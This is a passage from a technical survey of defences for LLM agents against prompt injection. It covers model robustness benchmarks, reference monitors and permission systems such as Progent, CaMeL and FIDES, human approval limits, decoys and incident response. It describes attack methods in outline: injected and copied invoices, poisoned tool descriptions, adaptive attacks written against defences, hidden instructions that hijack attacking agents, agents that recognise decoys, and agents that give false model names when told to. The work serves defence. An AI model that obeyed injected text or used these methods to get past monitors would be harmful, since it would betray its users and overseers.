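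Comparisons within one benchmark are more useful. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on Gray Swan's benchmark, where Opus 5 was the most robust model tested. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another developer. The rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, barely better than the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. On this test, robustness therefore improved between generations at Anthropic, but not at every developer.

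In browser tests, Opus 5 resisted every attack across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The tests used Anthropic's own software, so another company's browser agent may do worse with the same model. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true failure rate could still be about 2%.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, an attacking model it trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in direct attacks, where the user tries to override the developer's rules, GPT-Red succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks on Sol through tool results succeeded about 75 times as often. The indirect rates for the smaller models Terra and Luna were slightly lower, at 3.32% and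 2.94%.

OpenAI says that new training methods made GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. That claim is about attacks by malicious users, not indirect injection.

### Can retraining make attacks too expensive?

Researchers disagree about how much this progress is worth. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) argues that no model-level defence can give a guarantee while instructions and data share one channel. The fix for SQL injection does not work here, because natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data. The paper cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably made models keep the two apart. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

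Narisetty and colleagues accept such defences as one layer among several and do not claim that they always fail. The results of Nasr and colleagues support the argument by showing that particular defences broke, but they do not prove that every future defence must break.

The opposing view is that a defence only has to make attacks cost more than they earn. Developers can find new attacks, retrain on them and repeat, as companies do with spam filters. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 fits this view. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, attacks built on small open models failed against GPT-5, which also fits.

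In image classification, adversarial training worked when the developer searched for fresh attacks throughout training, but not when the developer used a fixed collection. Nasr and colleagues draw the same distinction to explain why StruQ and Meta SecAlign failed. An attacking model such as GPT-Red could supply fresh attacks continually, though image classifiers trained on fresh attacks became more robust without becoming secure.

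The argument that defences make attacks more expensive is weaker for the defences that operators add themselves. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting raised the median number of queries in successful attacks from 13 to 14, and PIGuard raised it to 46. The median understates PIGuard's effect because it leaves out attacks that never succeeded, but 46 automated queries still cost an attacker little.

Attacks are also becoming easier to develop. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes using coding assistants such as Claude Code to read a defence's code, find its hidden prompts and write attacks against it. This raised attack success by up to 50–60% against three defences, DataSentinel, MELON and DRIFT. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised for many tasks at once worked at least as well as those optimised for a single task, so an attacker can reuse an injection without knowing what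 each victim will ask.

The two positions concern different questions. Suppose an attacker sends one malicious email to each of 10,000 assistants. At a success rate of 5%, the attacker compromises 500 of them, and at 0.2%, only 20. Retraining that lowers the rate this much prevents most of the harm and may make a small fraud unprofitable. It does not protect a company whose payment agent can transfer a million dollars, because one success would pay for thousands of attempts. The evidence supports relying on a robust model where a single failure is tolerable. Otherwise, the operator needs a limit that holds even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

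### When a detector is worth its false alarms

A detector prevents harm only when it catches an attack that the agent's model would have obeyed. It is worth adding if

*a · s · d · H > (1 − a) · f · c*

Here *a* is the share of inputs that contain an attack, *s* is the chance that an attack would succeed without the detector, and *d* is the share of those otherwise successful attacks that the detector catches. *H* is the harm from one successful attack, *f* is the false-alarm rate, and *c* is the cost of one false alarm.

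Suppose an assistant reads a million documents, and 1 in 10,000 contains an attack. Of these 100 attacks, the model would obey five. A detector that catches 60% of those five and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would prevent three successful attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, or about 3,300 for each attack prevented. If each false alarm costs a dollar of someone's time, the detector saves money if the average successful attack would do more than about $3,300 of damage.

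With a model that obeys only 0.2% of attacks, the same detector would raise about 83,000 false alarms for each attack prevented. A detector therefore becomes harder to justify as the model improves, unless its false-alarm rate also falls.

The value of *d* also depends on the attacker. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues on two small Qwen models, spotlighting combined with a detector reduced the share of fixed attacks the models obeyed from 67% to 12% on one and from 86% to 0% on the other. Detectors catch far less when attackers adapt. For example, PIGuard let rewritten injections through in the tests by Ma and colleagues. An operator who expects mostly copied attacks can estimate *d* from tests with fixed attacks, but one who expects targeted attacks should assume the detector will catch few of them.

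Many injections contain little that a detector can recognise. One that got past Protect AI's detector looked like a company rule about deleting temporary files after rescheduling a meeting. The sentence is harmless on its own, and a detector strict enough to block it would also block real company rules. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors did not solve this problem, though they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

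The operator can improve the balance by using the detector selectively. An agent that pays invoices could screen only the invoices, where a successful attack is expensive and a person can review a flagged document before the payment is due. For an agent that summarises public reviews and has no access to private data, one successful attack usually does too little harm to justify thousands of false alarms.

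## Restricting what an agent may do

Developers who enforce restrictions outside the model assume that an attacker can make it request any tool call, so they use ordinary program code in the agent's loop to allow or block each call.

Security engineers call such a checkpoint a reference monitor. The idea goes back to a 1972 study for the US Air Force by James Anderson, whose three requirements Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents:

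- *The monitor checks every action.* In EchoLeak, the data left in an image address that the browser loaded, so a monitor that checked only tool calls would have missed it.
- *Nobody it restrains can alter it.* An agent that can edit files must not be able to edit the file that contains its own rules.
- *It is small enough for people to verify.* A short program that compares values can meet this requirement. A language model that judges each call cannot, because nobody can work through all its possible answers.

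A related principle from the 1970s is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Most agents break it because they hold all of their user's permissions during every task.

### An invoice without any defence

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find this month's invoice from a supplier, Harbour Paper, in the inbox and pay it. The assistant can search email, send email and make payments. Its search returns the real invoice, for $1,840, and an email from an attacker that tells the assistant to forward recent messages to an outside address and pay a $9,500 late fee into the attacker's account.

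If the model obeys and there is no defence, it requests the forwarding and both payments, and the program carries them all out. The assistant then reports, truthfully, that it has paid the invoice.

### Rules for each call

The simplest monitor is an allow-list of tools. Paying an invoice requires searching email and making a payment, so the operator allows only the tools for those two actions during this task. This blocks the forwarding, but the late fee still goes through because the payment tool is allowed.

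The monitor therefore has to check the details of each call as well. Limiting the agent to one payment of up to $2,000 would stop the late fee, but an attacker who guessed the limit could ask for $1,900 and have the agent pay it before the real invoice. Only a rule that also specifies the receiving account would stop that.

Such checks are easy to write badly. Aljumaily and colleagues built four monitors and tested them against 33 attack variants, including extra recipients in an address field and web addresses that resemble approved ones. They also attacked two small Qwen2.5 models behind each monitor, with 156 attempts per model.

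| Monitor | Variants it would let through, of 33 | Attacks completed, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Attacks completed, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 66% | 86% |
| Tool allow-list | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on details | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened checks on details | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

The simple and hardened checks did about equally well in tests with real models because the attacks in those tests did not vary how the details were written. The simple checks would have done much worse against an attacker who tried different spellings. Every attack that passed the strictest monitor had the agent write a false statement into a report it was allowed to write. That monitor's rules match the test's own definition of an authorised action, so its low rates are partly a result of the test's design.

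The strictest monitor did not make the agents less useful here. The larger model completed 99% of ordinary tasks with or without it. The smaller model's completion rate rose from 50% to 71%, because the monitor also stopped many of the model's own mistakes.

Nobody can write rules by hand for every request an office assistant might receive. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write them:

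1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules that allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions.
2. Ordinary code compares each call with the rules. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and the code blocks any call that matches no rule.
3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose changes to the rules.
4. A solver, which is a program that checks logical conditions, compares the old rules *P* with the new rules *P′*. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

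*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

Any other change needs approval, so an attacker who fools the rule-writing model can gain a new permission only if whoever handles approvals grants it.

In the invoice case, the initial rules might allow only an email search. Permission to pay would then be new, and a person could inspect it. But because the user did not name an account, the initial rules might instead allow a payment to any account. A change that restricts payments to the attacker's account would then count as a narrowing and take effect without approval, because the solver can check whether a permission is new but not whether an account number is genuine.

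### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Another group of designs prevents injected text from influencing which calls the agent makes. In Willison's dual-model design, a planning model reads the user's request and chooses the calls, but never reads the retrieved text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The program stores each result under a name, and the planner works only with the names:

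1. The planner requests a search for the invoice, and the program stores the result as *email1*.
2. The planner has the quarantined model extract the amount and the account number, which the program stores as *amount1* and *account1*.
3. The planner requests a payment of *amount1* to *account1*, and the program fills in the values.

The attacker's instructions now reach only the quarantined model. They can make it return a false value, but they cannot add a payment or forward an email.

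CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, builds on this idea. It plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, and a custom interpreter runs them. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this record before every call. An operator could therefore block payments to account numbers that came from an email.

Planning in advance fails when the next step depends on what a document contains, as in "do everything on my to-do list". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sorts the user tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark by whether they have this dependency. It was present in 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

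An operator can also isolate whole agents from each other. One agent could read the inbox but have no access to payments. It would fill in a form with the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount, and pass it to a second agent that pays. The form should have no free-text field, since an attacker could use one to pass instructions to the second agent.

Isolation can also limit the effect of poisoned tool descriptions, which a planner reads even in a dual-model design. Shi, Wang and colleagues propose Tool-Guard, which checks whether each requested call fits the task and whether its details have a known source. If a call fails this check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list and runs the planner once with each list, so a description in one list can't influence how the planner uses tools in the other. They report a negligible attack success rate and about 50% higher token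 use, but so far only in their own tests.

### Labels that follow the data

Taint tracking marks data from untrusted sources and carries the mark over to everything derived from it. FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, gives each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything derived from both *x* and *y* is untrusted if either of them is, and its permitted readers are

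*readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*

A model's answer takes the combined label of everything in its input, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced the answer. If the label on a contract lets only Ana and Ben read it, and the label on a price list lets only Ben and Carla read it, then only Ben may read a summary of both.

The program uses these labels to enforce two rules. It allows a call with serious consequences only if the call was based on trusted data, and it allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is one of that data's permitted readers. In the invoice case, the first rule blocks the late fee, and both rules block the forwarding.

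The first rule also blocks the real payment in an ordinary agent, because the model has read untrusted email before requesting the payment. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted values behind names, as the dual-model design does, while the planner still sees trusted fields. The decision to pay then counts as trusted even though the amount does not. The operator has to decide which details may be untrusted. It is usually reasonable to allow untrusted text in an outgoing message, but not an untrusted recipient.

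FIDES also lets the planner see very short answers from the quarantined model, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer controls one bit of information. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so eight options carry at most three. A ten-digit account number carries about 33 bits, enough to specify any account. Restricting the form of an answer therefore protects the choice of action much better than the details of a payment.

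### Human approval

The operator can also have the program request a person's approval before it sends a payment. This works best when the request includes facts the person can judge. They are more likely to refuse "Pay $9,500 to an account you have never used, based on details from an unknown sender's email?" than "Allow payment?", which they may approve without thinking.

People also tire of such requests, and an attacker can exploit this by making the agent ask repeatedly. If a reviewer approves one harmful request in ten, and the decisions are independent, 20 harmful requests give the attacker an 88% chance of at least one approval. A limit of two requests per task reduces this to 19%. The program should enforce the limit by automatically refusing further requests.

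Aljumaily and colleagues simulated reviewers who start by catching 90% of harmful requests and get worse as requests accumulate. With no monitor, a fully compromised model obtained approval for a severe action in every episode. Limiting the model to one request per episode reduced this to 17.3% of episodes.

Asking for approval of severe actions added nothing behind the strictest monitor, because the monitor had already blocked the harmful ones. Asking about milder actions after the agent had read untrusted content cut the average harm by 62%, but required roughly one request for every two ordinary tasks. No real people took part, so these numbers depend on the assumed error rates. The case for a limit is stronger because it follows from the arithmetic of repeated tries.

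In Shi, He and colleagues' tests, only 6% of changes to the rules needed approval, and human review reduced the attack success rate to 0%. People reviewing rules in an experiment are probably more attentive than an employee who wants an invoice paid.

### When the attacker supplies the account number

The attacker could instead send a copy of Harbour Paper's invoice with a different account number. The user has authorised the payment, the amount is right and the assistant chooses the correct tool. The email contains no instructions, so a detector that looks for injected instructions would find nothing.

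| Defence | What happens to the copied invoice |
|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | The assistant pays it, because the payment tool is allowed |
| Limit on the amount | The assistant pays it, because the amount is normal |
| Dual-model design | The quarantined model correctly extracts the false number, and the assistant pays |
| Labels, with untrusted account numbers allowed | The assistant pays it |
| Labels, with only trusted account numbers allowed | The program blocks it, along with the real invoice |
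| Approval | The result depends on whether the user checks the number |

Labels cannot separate the two invoices, because the real account number also arrived by email. Aljumaily and colleagues say their monitors do not help when a task legitimately takes a value from untrusted data. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks that must act on untrusted content the field's deepest open problem.

For payments, the operator can avoid the problem by having the agent take account numbers from a register of suppliers' accounts, which staff maintain and the agent can read but not change. The agent takes only the invoice number and the amount from the email. When a supplier announces new bank details, staff call a telephone number already on file before updating the register. At worst, an attacker can then cause a wrong payment to the real supplier, which the company can probably recover.

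This slows the first payment to each supplier, and it works only for values that someone can record in advance. An assistant asked to reply to a new customer has no register to consult. Checking that an email came from its stated domain helps against impostors, but not against someone who has taken over the supplier's mailbox.

### How the designs performed

Three of the designs have results on AgentDojo. The tests used different models and settings, so the rows are not a ranking.

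| Test | Attack success without the design | Attack success with it | User tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, by its designers | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, replication from June 2026 | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% and 27.1%, under attack |
| FIDES, by its designers | 152 successes | 0 successes | 84% and 50%, with no attack |
| CaMeL, by its designers | Not given | No successes within its threat model | 84% and 77% |

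Progent's initial rules alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. Shi, He and colleagues reached 1.0% with every request for new permissions approved automatically, which is a hard test of the rules. On another benchmark, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

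Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B in the replication, both as the agent and to write the rules. They used eight user tasks in each of three environments and ran everything three times. In one environment no attack succeeded even without a defence, which lowers all the averages. Excluding that environment, attacks succeeded about 39% of the time without Progent and 6% with it. The loss of usefulness may come from the small model writing poor rules, whereas Shi, He and colleagues used GPT-4o. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

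The researchers then wrote an attack for Progent that presented the malicious call as a routine step the user had already authorised, so that the rule-writing model would permit it. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. The milder wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The study has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers' company builds security tools on the same principle.

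Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with almost perfect labels, marking as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses. An operator facing unknown attacks cannot do this. They also reclassified by hand a few cases that the benchmark had counted as successful attacks, for example because the program had blocked the call. The share of tasks that FIDES completed depended on the model. In the travel environment, it was 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a reasoning model.

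Narisetty and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's o3 model under attack, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. This nearly tripled the running cost.

The broadest comparison is AutoDojo, in which Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using injections that a language model rewrote over six rounds. On GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. Rewriting the injections did not raise the success rate against Progent, but it raised the rate from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which combines a plan made in advance with a model that looks for conflicting instructions.

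CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, while DRIFT reduced it by 18 points on GPT-4o mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL looks less practical here than in its designers' tests, where it completed 77% of tasks with a stronger model.

The defenses differed most clearly when users let a document decide what the agent should do. On GPT-4o mini, attacks on these tasks succeeded 46% to 54% of the time against three filters that screen incoming text. They succeeded at most 11% of the time against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, which accepts a sensitive value only if it traces back to the user. The rules often allowed the agent only to read, which probably also kept it from doing what the user wanted. Some AutoDojo researchers also developed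 ROPE and DRIFT, so other groups should repeat the comparison.

None of these tests was as severe as the one Nasr and colleagues ran on model-level defences, in which attackers had large budgets and full knowledge of each design. There is still reason to expect enforcement to hold up better, because an attacker who persuades the model must also reach the goal through permitted calls, corrupt the rules or labels, or deceive a person. The low attack success rates are provisional until someone tests attacks on each of those points.

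### What rules and labels leave open

Labels protect a system only to the extent that they are accurate. If a user pastes a supplier's message into the chat, the system treats any attacker's text in it as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues also note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted is safer, but it blocks more legitimate work until someone completes the labels.

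*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write Progent's rules by hand, and that malicious tool results may cause the update mechanism to loosen them. The solver catches loosened rules, but it can't check the initial rules because it has no earlier ones to compare them with. Shi, Wang and colleagues exploited this kind of weakness by poisoning tool descriptions to mislead the models that write rules for Progent and DRIFT. An operator should therefore review tool descriptions before a model uses them to write rules, and again whenever a supplier changes them.

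An agent's behaviour can reveal private data even if the agent never sends it. Suppose the assistant opens a supplier's payment page only when the company's balance covers the invoice. The page's owner then learns something about the balance. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such side channels in CaMeL itself, one of which involves an error that the attacker triggers. FIDES does not cover them either. Costa and colleagues explain that closing them completely would require forbidding almost every externally visible call after the agent has read something private. Most offices can accept a small leak, but an agent that handles secrets a single bit could reveal, such as whether a merger will go ahead, should not have outside access at all.

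Restricting tool calls does not stop an attacker from making the model give false answers. For example, an injected email could lead the quarantined model to report that Harbour Paper has sent no invoice, and the supplier would go unpaid. Progent and CaMeL both treat this kind of harm as out of scope. Showing the user the original email next to the summary makes such an answer easier to catch.

The loss of usefulness is partly deliberate. FIDES, as designed, blocked most banking tasks in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. But users whose assistant is often blocked may press for broader permissions or paste documents in as their own requests, and either would undo the protection.

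### An order of work for an existing agent

CaMeL requires the operator to rebuild the agent. Progent can run as a separate program between an existing agent and its tool servers, although it then does not check calls to tools built into the agent. It makes sense for most operators to start with checks on tool calls and rebuild the agent later, if at all.

1. Remove every tool and every source of data that the agent's tasks do not need. This costs little and reduces the number of rules to write.
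2. Send all remaining calls through one checkpoint that blocks anything no rule allows. Include built-in tools, links and images, and keep the rules where the agent cannot change them.
3. Write rules by hand for the few calls that could do serious damage, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Convert addresses, numbers and file paths to a standard form before comparing them.
4. Move account numbers and other critical values into a register that the agent can only read.
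5. Label data by source, starting with a crude version. Once a session has read private data, block messages to outsiders. Once it has read untrusted text, require approval for any call that changes something.
6. Show the reviewer the exact details and where each one came from, and set a limit on requests per task.
7. Run a few weeks of ordinary tasks through the rules without enforcing them on low-risk calls, and see which legitimate calls they would have blocked. Correct those rules before users start looking for ways around them.
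8. Attack the system with full knowledge of its rules. Include attacks that use only permitted calls, such as the copied invoice, and repeat the test whenever a tool, a description or the model changes.

An operator without time for all of this should complete the first four steps for payments and outgoing messages before extending any of them to the rest of the agent. If the agent still must take serious actions based on text that strangers can write, the operator can rebuild it around a planner that never reads that text, or leave those actions to a person.

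## Decoys, alarms and response

A decoy is a credential, file, tool or server with no real function, so anyone who uses it has probably either made a mistake or started an attack. It can therefore reveal an attack that nobody foresaw, while rules on tool calls stop only the actions that someone thought to forbid.

### Why decoys raise few false alarms

When attacks are rare, most of an ordinary detector's alarms are false. A decoy largely avoids this problem because normal work gives people no reason to touch it. Suppose a million sessions contain 100 attacks, and 30 of the attackers try a planted password, as do ten employees by accident. Three in four of the decoy's alarms are real, compared with about one in a hundred for the detector in the earlier base-rate example. The decoy also raises few enough alarms for someone to investigate them all. But it is a poor replacement for other defences,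 since it caught only 30 of the 100 attacks and the detector caught 99.

A decoy on the public internet gets many innocent visitors, because search engines and research projects constantly scan for servers. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) therefore treats contact with a public decoy as suspicious but not as proof of an attack. A decoy inside a company's network gets far fewer innocent visitors, although the operator may have to exempt the company's backup software and security scanners from the alarm.

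| Decoy | What sets off the alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted credential | Someone tries to log in with it | Thieves who never try it |
| Planted file or record | Someone opens it, or its contents appear in an outgoing message | Theft of other files |
| Fake tool offered to an agent | The agent calls it | Injected instructions that use a real tool |
| Imitation model server | Someone connects to it or tries to exploit it | Attacks on the real server |
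| Decoy model | A separate detector sends a request there | Attacks the detector does not recognise |

An operator could give an email assistant a fake tool that appears to export the whole mailbox but only raises an alarm. No task needs this tool, but the model might sometimes call it by mistake, so the operator should first count how often that happens during ordinary work. A planted record is harder for an attacker to avoid. The operator can put an invented contract among the real ones and have the checkpoint search every outgoing call for its reference number. This catches bulk theft through any tool, unless the model rewords or encodes the number.

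A company worried about model inversion could add an invented employee to its face recognition service. Legitimate users have no reason to query that name, but an attacker reconstructing the whole staff probably would. Trapdoors in classifiers and the false targets in Trap-MID are decoys built into the model itself. Apart from trapdoors, defenders have few places to put a decoy against evasion, because the attacker can prepare elsewhere and submit a single input to the real model.

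### What imitation model servers recorded

Elzer and colleagues built Ollure, which imitates Ollama, a popular program for running language models on your own hardware. Ollure has no model behind it. Four copies ran for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. About 79% of the requests only asked for the software version or which models were available. Many of the prompts were simple sums, probably to check that a model was answering.

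Other visitors were clearly attacking. They tried to read stored passwords and keys, install cryptocurrency miners, or make the supposed model read and write files through tools.

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a decoy that imitates 14 services, including self-hosted model servers and commercial interfaces. The decoy draws its answers from prepared sets and never runs anything a visitor sends. An operating system rule also blocks new outgoing connections, so a bug could not turn the decoy into a relay for attacks on others.

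In eight weeks, InferD recorded 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Three of those addresses sent 601 requests containing a program that searches a server for cloud credentials. The program was designed to hide what it found in an ordinary-looking list of tools within the server's own reply, so operators who watch only for unusual outgoing connections would miss the theft. An extended version appeared three days after the first, which suggests that someone was still developing it.

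Both studies measured attack traffic, which is a poor guide to harm. One address sent Ollure 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, so request counts are an unreliable indicator of the number of attackers. Neither decoy had a real system behind it, so the studies cannot show how many attacks would have succeeded or how many the decoys prevented. Operators can use the studies to see which weaknesses attackers are trying.

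Nobody used InferD's planted credentials, but this is weak evidence about how thieves behave because Hammouchi and Lenzini had not yet placed any in the locations where thieves collect credentials. Ollure had no trained model, so it could not provide data on model inversion.

### Sending suspicious requests to a decoy model

HoneyRoute (Jin, 2026) is a layer that sits in front of a language model and scores each request for seven kinds of abuse. If any score exceeds its threshold, the request goes to a decoy model, which answers while the system records the exchange.

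In a test with 61 malicious and 42 ordinary requests, HoneyRoute caught 91.8% of the malicious ones and added a median delay of 38 milliseconds. Its precision was 90.3%, so it also diverted six ordinary requests. Jin also reports no false alarms at 95% recall, but that result can't come from the same scores, because loosening the threshold to catch more attacks cannot remove false alarms. In a larger test, HoneyRoute caught 98% of attacks with a precision of 82%, which implies it diverted about a quarter of the ordinary requests.

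If attacks are rare, nearly everyone sent to the decoy would be a legitimate user, so the decoy has to give good answers. In a test scored by a judge model, a decoy from the same model family gave answers equivalent to the real model's for 92.9% of ordinary requests. Adding a fake credential to every answer reduced this to 7.6%. Adding one only when a request looked suspicious raised it to 88.9%, although 38.7% of ordinary requests still received a fake credential. These figures are better evidence of how well the decoy serves misdirected users than of whether attackers would notice it.

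A decoy that closely imitates the real model can also give attackers what they want. If the developer trained it on the same private photographs, it may leak the same faces, and if it has working tools, an injected instruction can still misuse them. A decoy should therefore have no private training data or real permissions, although this makes a convincing imitation harder to build. HoneyRoute reduced the real model's token use by 97.8% in a simulated flood of requests, so it may be more useful for protecting capacity than secrets. The study has a single author, and others should repeat it.

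Dai and Dong (2026) use a related method against model extraction in *Let Them Steal*. When an account's queries look like copying, their system mentions accurate but useless facts in its answers. Attackers who build each question from the previous answer then waste queries on those facts. The method reduced the copied model's agreement with the original by a modest 6.2% on average, and it has less effect on attackers who choose their questions in advance.

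### Decoys for attacking agents

An agent that attacks a server has to read the server's replies, so the defender can use those replies to influence it. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that runs a decoy file server and a login page with deliberate flaws. When an agent exploits one of them, the reply contains instructions that a person watching the screen would not see. These either keep the agent busy with pointless steps or make it give the defender control of the attacker's machine. The paper reports that Mantis worked more than 95% of the time, but the tests used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

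Newer agents are harder to distract. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 fixed decoys on six models and found that the decoys influenced, on average, fewer than a fifth of an agent's first 20 steps. The system it presents instead extends the decoy as the agent explores it. If the agent opens a file that does not exist yet, a small language model writes it. Ordinary code then checks the new file against a record of everything the agent has already seen to keep the details consistent.

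The designers paired four attacking models with 15 vulnerable web applications. The decoys absorbed 49.9% of the agents' tool calls, and 89.5% of the agents' claims of success relied on evidence from the decoys. No agent exploited a real target within three attempts in any of the 60 pairings. This result is a closer measure of prevented harm than a count of requests, but interpreting it requires knowing how many targets the same agents would have exploited without the decoys. Even with no successes in 60 pairings, the true success rate could be about 5%.

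Decoys can also help identify the AI model behind an attack. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built services that release supposed secrets only after the visiting agent names its model and writes texts such as log entries. A classifier then compares these texts with samples from 15 known models. On the two services that collected such texts, the combined method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs.

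Another service identifies the harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls. It observes how long the harness waits for a slow answer, whether the harness hides passwords from the model, and whether it makes several calls at once. It identified the harness correctly in 92% of runs across four harnesses.

Identifying the models depended mostly on the agents' own declarations. The texts alone were enough to identify the model in only 45% and 54% of runs on the two services. In a smaller test with six models, the researchers told the agents to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92% of runs. When an agent lied, the classifier still identified the right model from its texts in 77% of runs, but it already had samples of each model doing the same tasks.

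### When attackers look for decoys

*Rouxii* (2026) describes an attacking agent whose instructions list the typical signs of a decoy. Across 11 network setups and three models, the agent correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time, compared with 19% without those instructions. It mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time, so it missed few real targets by being cautious. A decoy that works only while attackers are unaware of it could therefore lose most of its value when an attacker changes one prompt.

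Some signs that a system is a decoy are hard to remove. Hammouchi and Lenzini acknowledge that a visitor can expose InferD by asking a question that requires reasoning, or by noticing that a supposed language model answers within milliseconds. Ollure adds realistic delays, but like InferD, it has no model to answer an unexpected question.

Hidden instructions can reveal a decoy even more clearly. In the fingerprinting study, a published prompt injection never obtained the agent's real model name in 30 runs, while the paperwork method succeeded in 14 of 15. Every agent recognised the injection as an attack on itself, and some warned their operator about the trap. Mantis was designed for other goals, so the results are not directly comparable, but its 2024 success rate can no longer be relied on.

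Decoys still have some value when attackers know to expect them. An attacker usually has to probe an imitation server to recognise it, and inside a company's network that probe should already raise an alarm. A planted credential is harder to recognise. If its format and location match those of real credentials, the attacker may have to use it to find out whether it works.

Using more decoys also helps. An attacker who recognises each decoy 97% of the time has about a 26% chance of missing at least one of ten, if the errors are independent. Ten copies of the same decoy would help much less, because the attacker would probably recognise all of them by the same sign. Pasquini and colleagues call deception a depreciating asset and use AI agents to design and test new traps automatically. A defender without such a system should at least change the default names, responses and timings of open-source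 decoys.

Attackers can also target decoys. The Rouxii researchers disabled Conpot, which imitates industrial equipment, without triggering the monitor that checks whether it is running. They also made GasPot, which imitates fuel tank gauges, report false information about attacks. Operators should isolate decoys from real systems and regularly send each one a test request to check that its alarm still works.

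### What to do after an alarm

The response should stop the damage without destroying the evidence. Before ending an agent's session, the surrounding program should save everything the model received, including tool descriptions and memory, along with every tool call and result. Without this record, it may be impossible to find the injected text and remove it elsewhere. The logs may contain private data, so they need their own access limits.

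| Step | Evasion | Model inversion | Tool misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Block the input and isolate any computer that ran a malicious file | Suspend the account and limit queries about the targeted people | Save the session, end it and block its remaining calls |
| Revoke | Replace credentials the malware could reach | Cancel the access keys used for the queries | Replace every credential the agent could read |
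| Investigate | Recheck accepted inputs for the same trick | Search all accounts for similar queries | Trace the injected text to its source and find other agents that read it |
| Repair | Add another check, then retrain on verified examples | Restrict outputs, or withdraw the model and retrain it | Clear tampered memory, reverse harmful actions and correct the rules |
| Notify | People who relied on the wrong result | People whose data the attacker may have recovered | Owners of leaked data and recipients of false messages |

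Ending a session does not cancel a password that the attacker has already copied. The operator should assume that an attacker who used a planted credential also found the real ones stored beside it.

The safest way to remove a malicious instruction from an agent's memory is to restore a copy made before the attack, but this also deletes legitimate entries saved after the copy was made. If the program labels each entry with its source, the operator can instead delete every entry that came from the malicious document. The operator also has to delete the document itself, or the agent may read it and save the same instruction again.

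Restricting the interface after a model inversion attack does not stop an attacker who has stolen the weights, and retraining without a person's records protects only later versions of the model. If someone may be able to impersonate an employee to a face recognition system, the company should immediately switch that employee to another login method. Privacy laws may also set a deadline for reporting a leak, so whoever handles the alarm should record when it sounded and involve the legal team early.

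### How attackers can misuse automatic responses

Software can save logs, end a session and cancel a credential within seconds, while a person might take hours. But an attacker who knows the response can trigger it on purpose. Suppose an email with injected instructions makes an assistant call a fake tool, and each call suspends the assistant for an hour. Sending the email to 1,000 employees could then suspend their assistants for up to 1,000 hours in total. The software should instead quarantine the email and restart the session without it.

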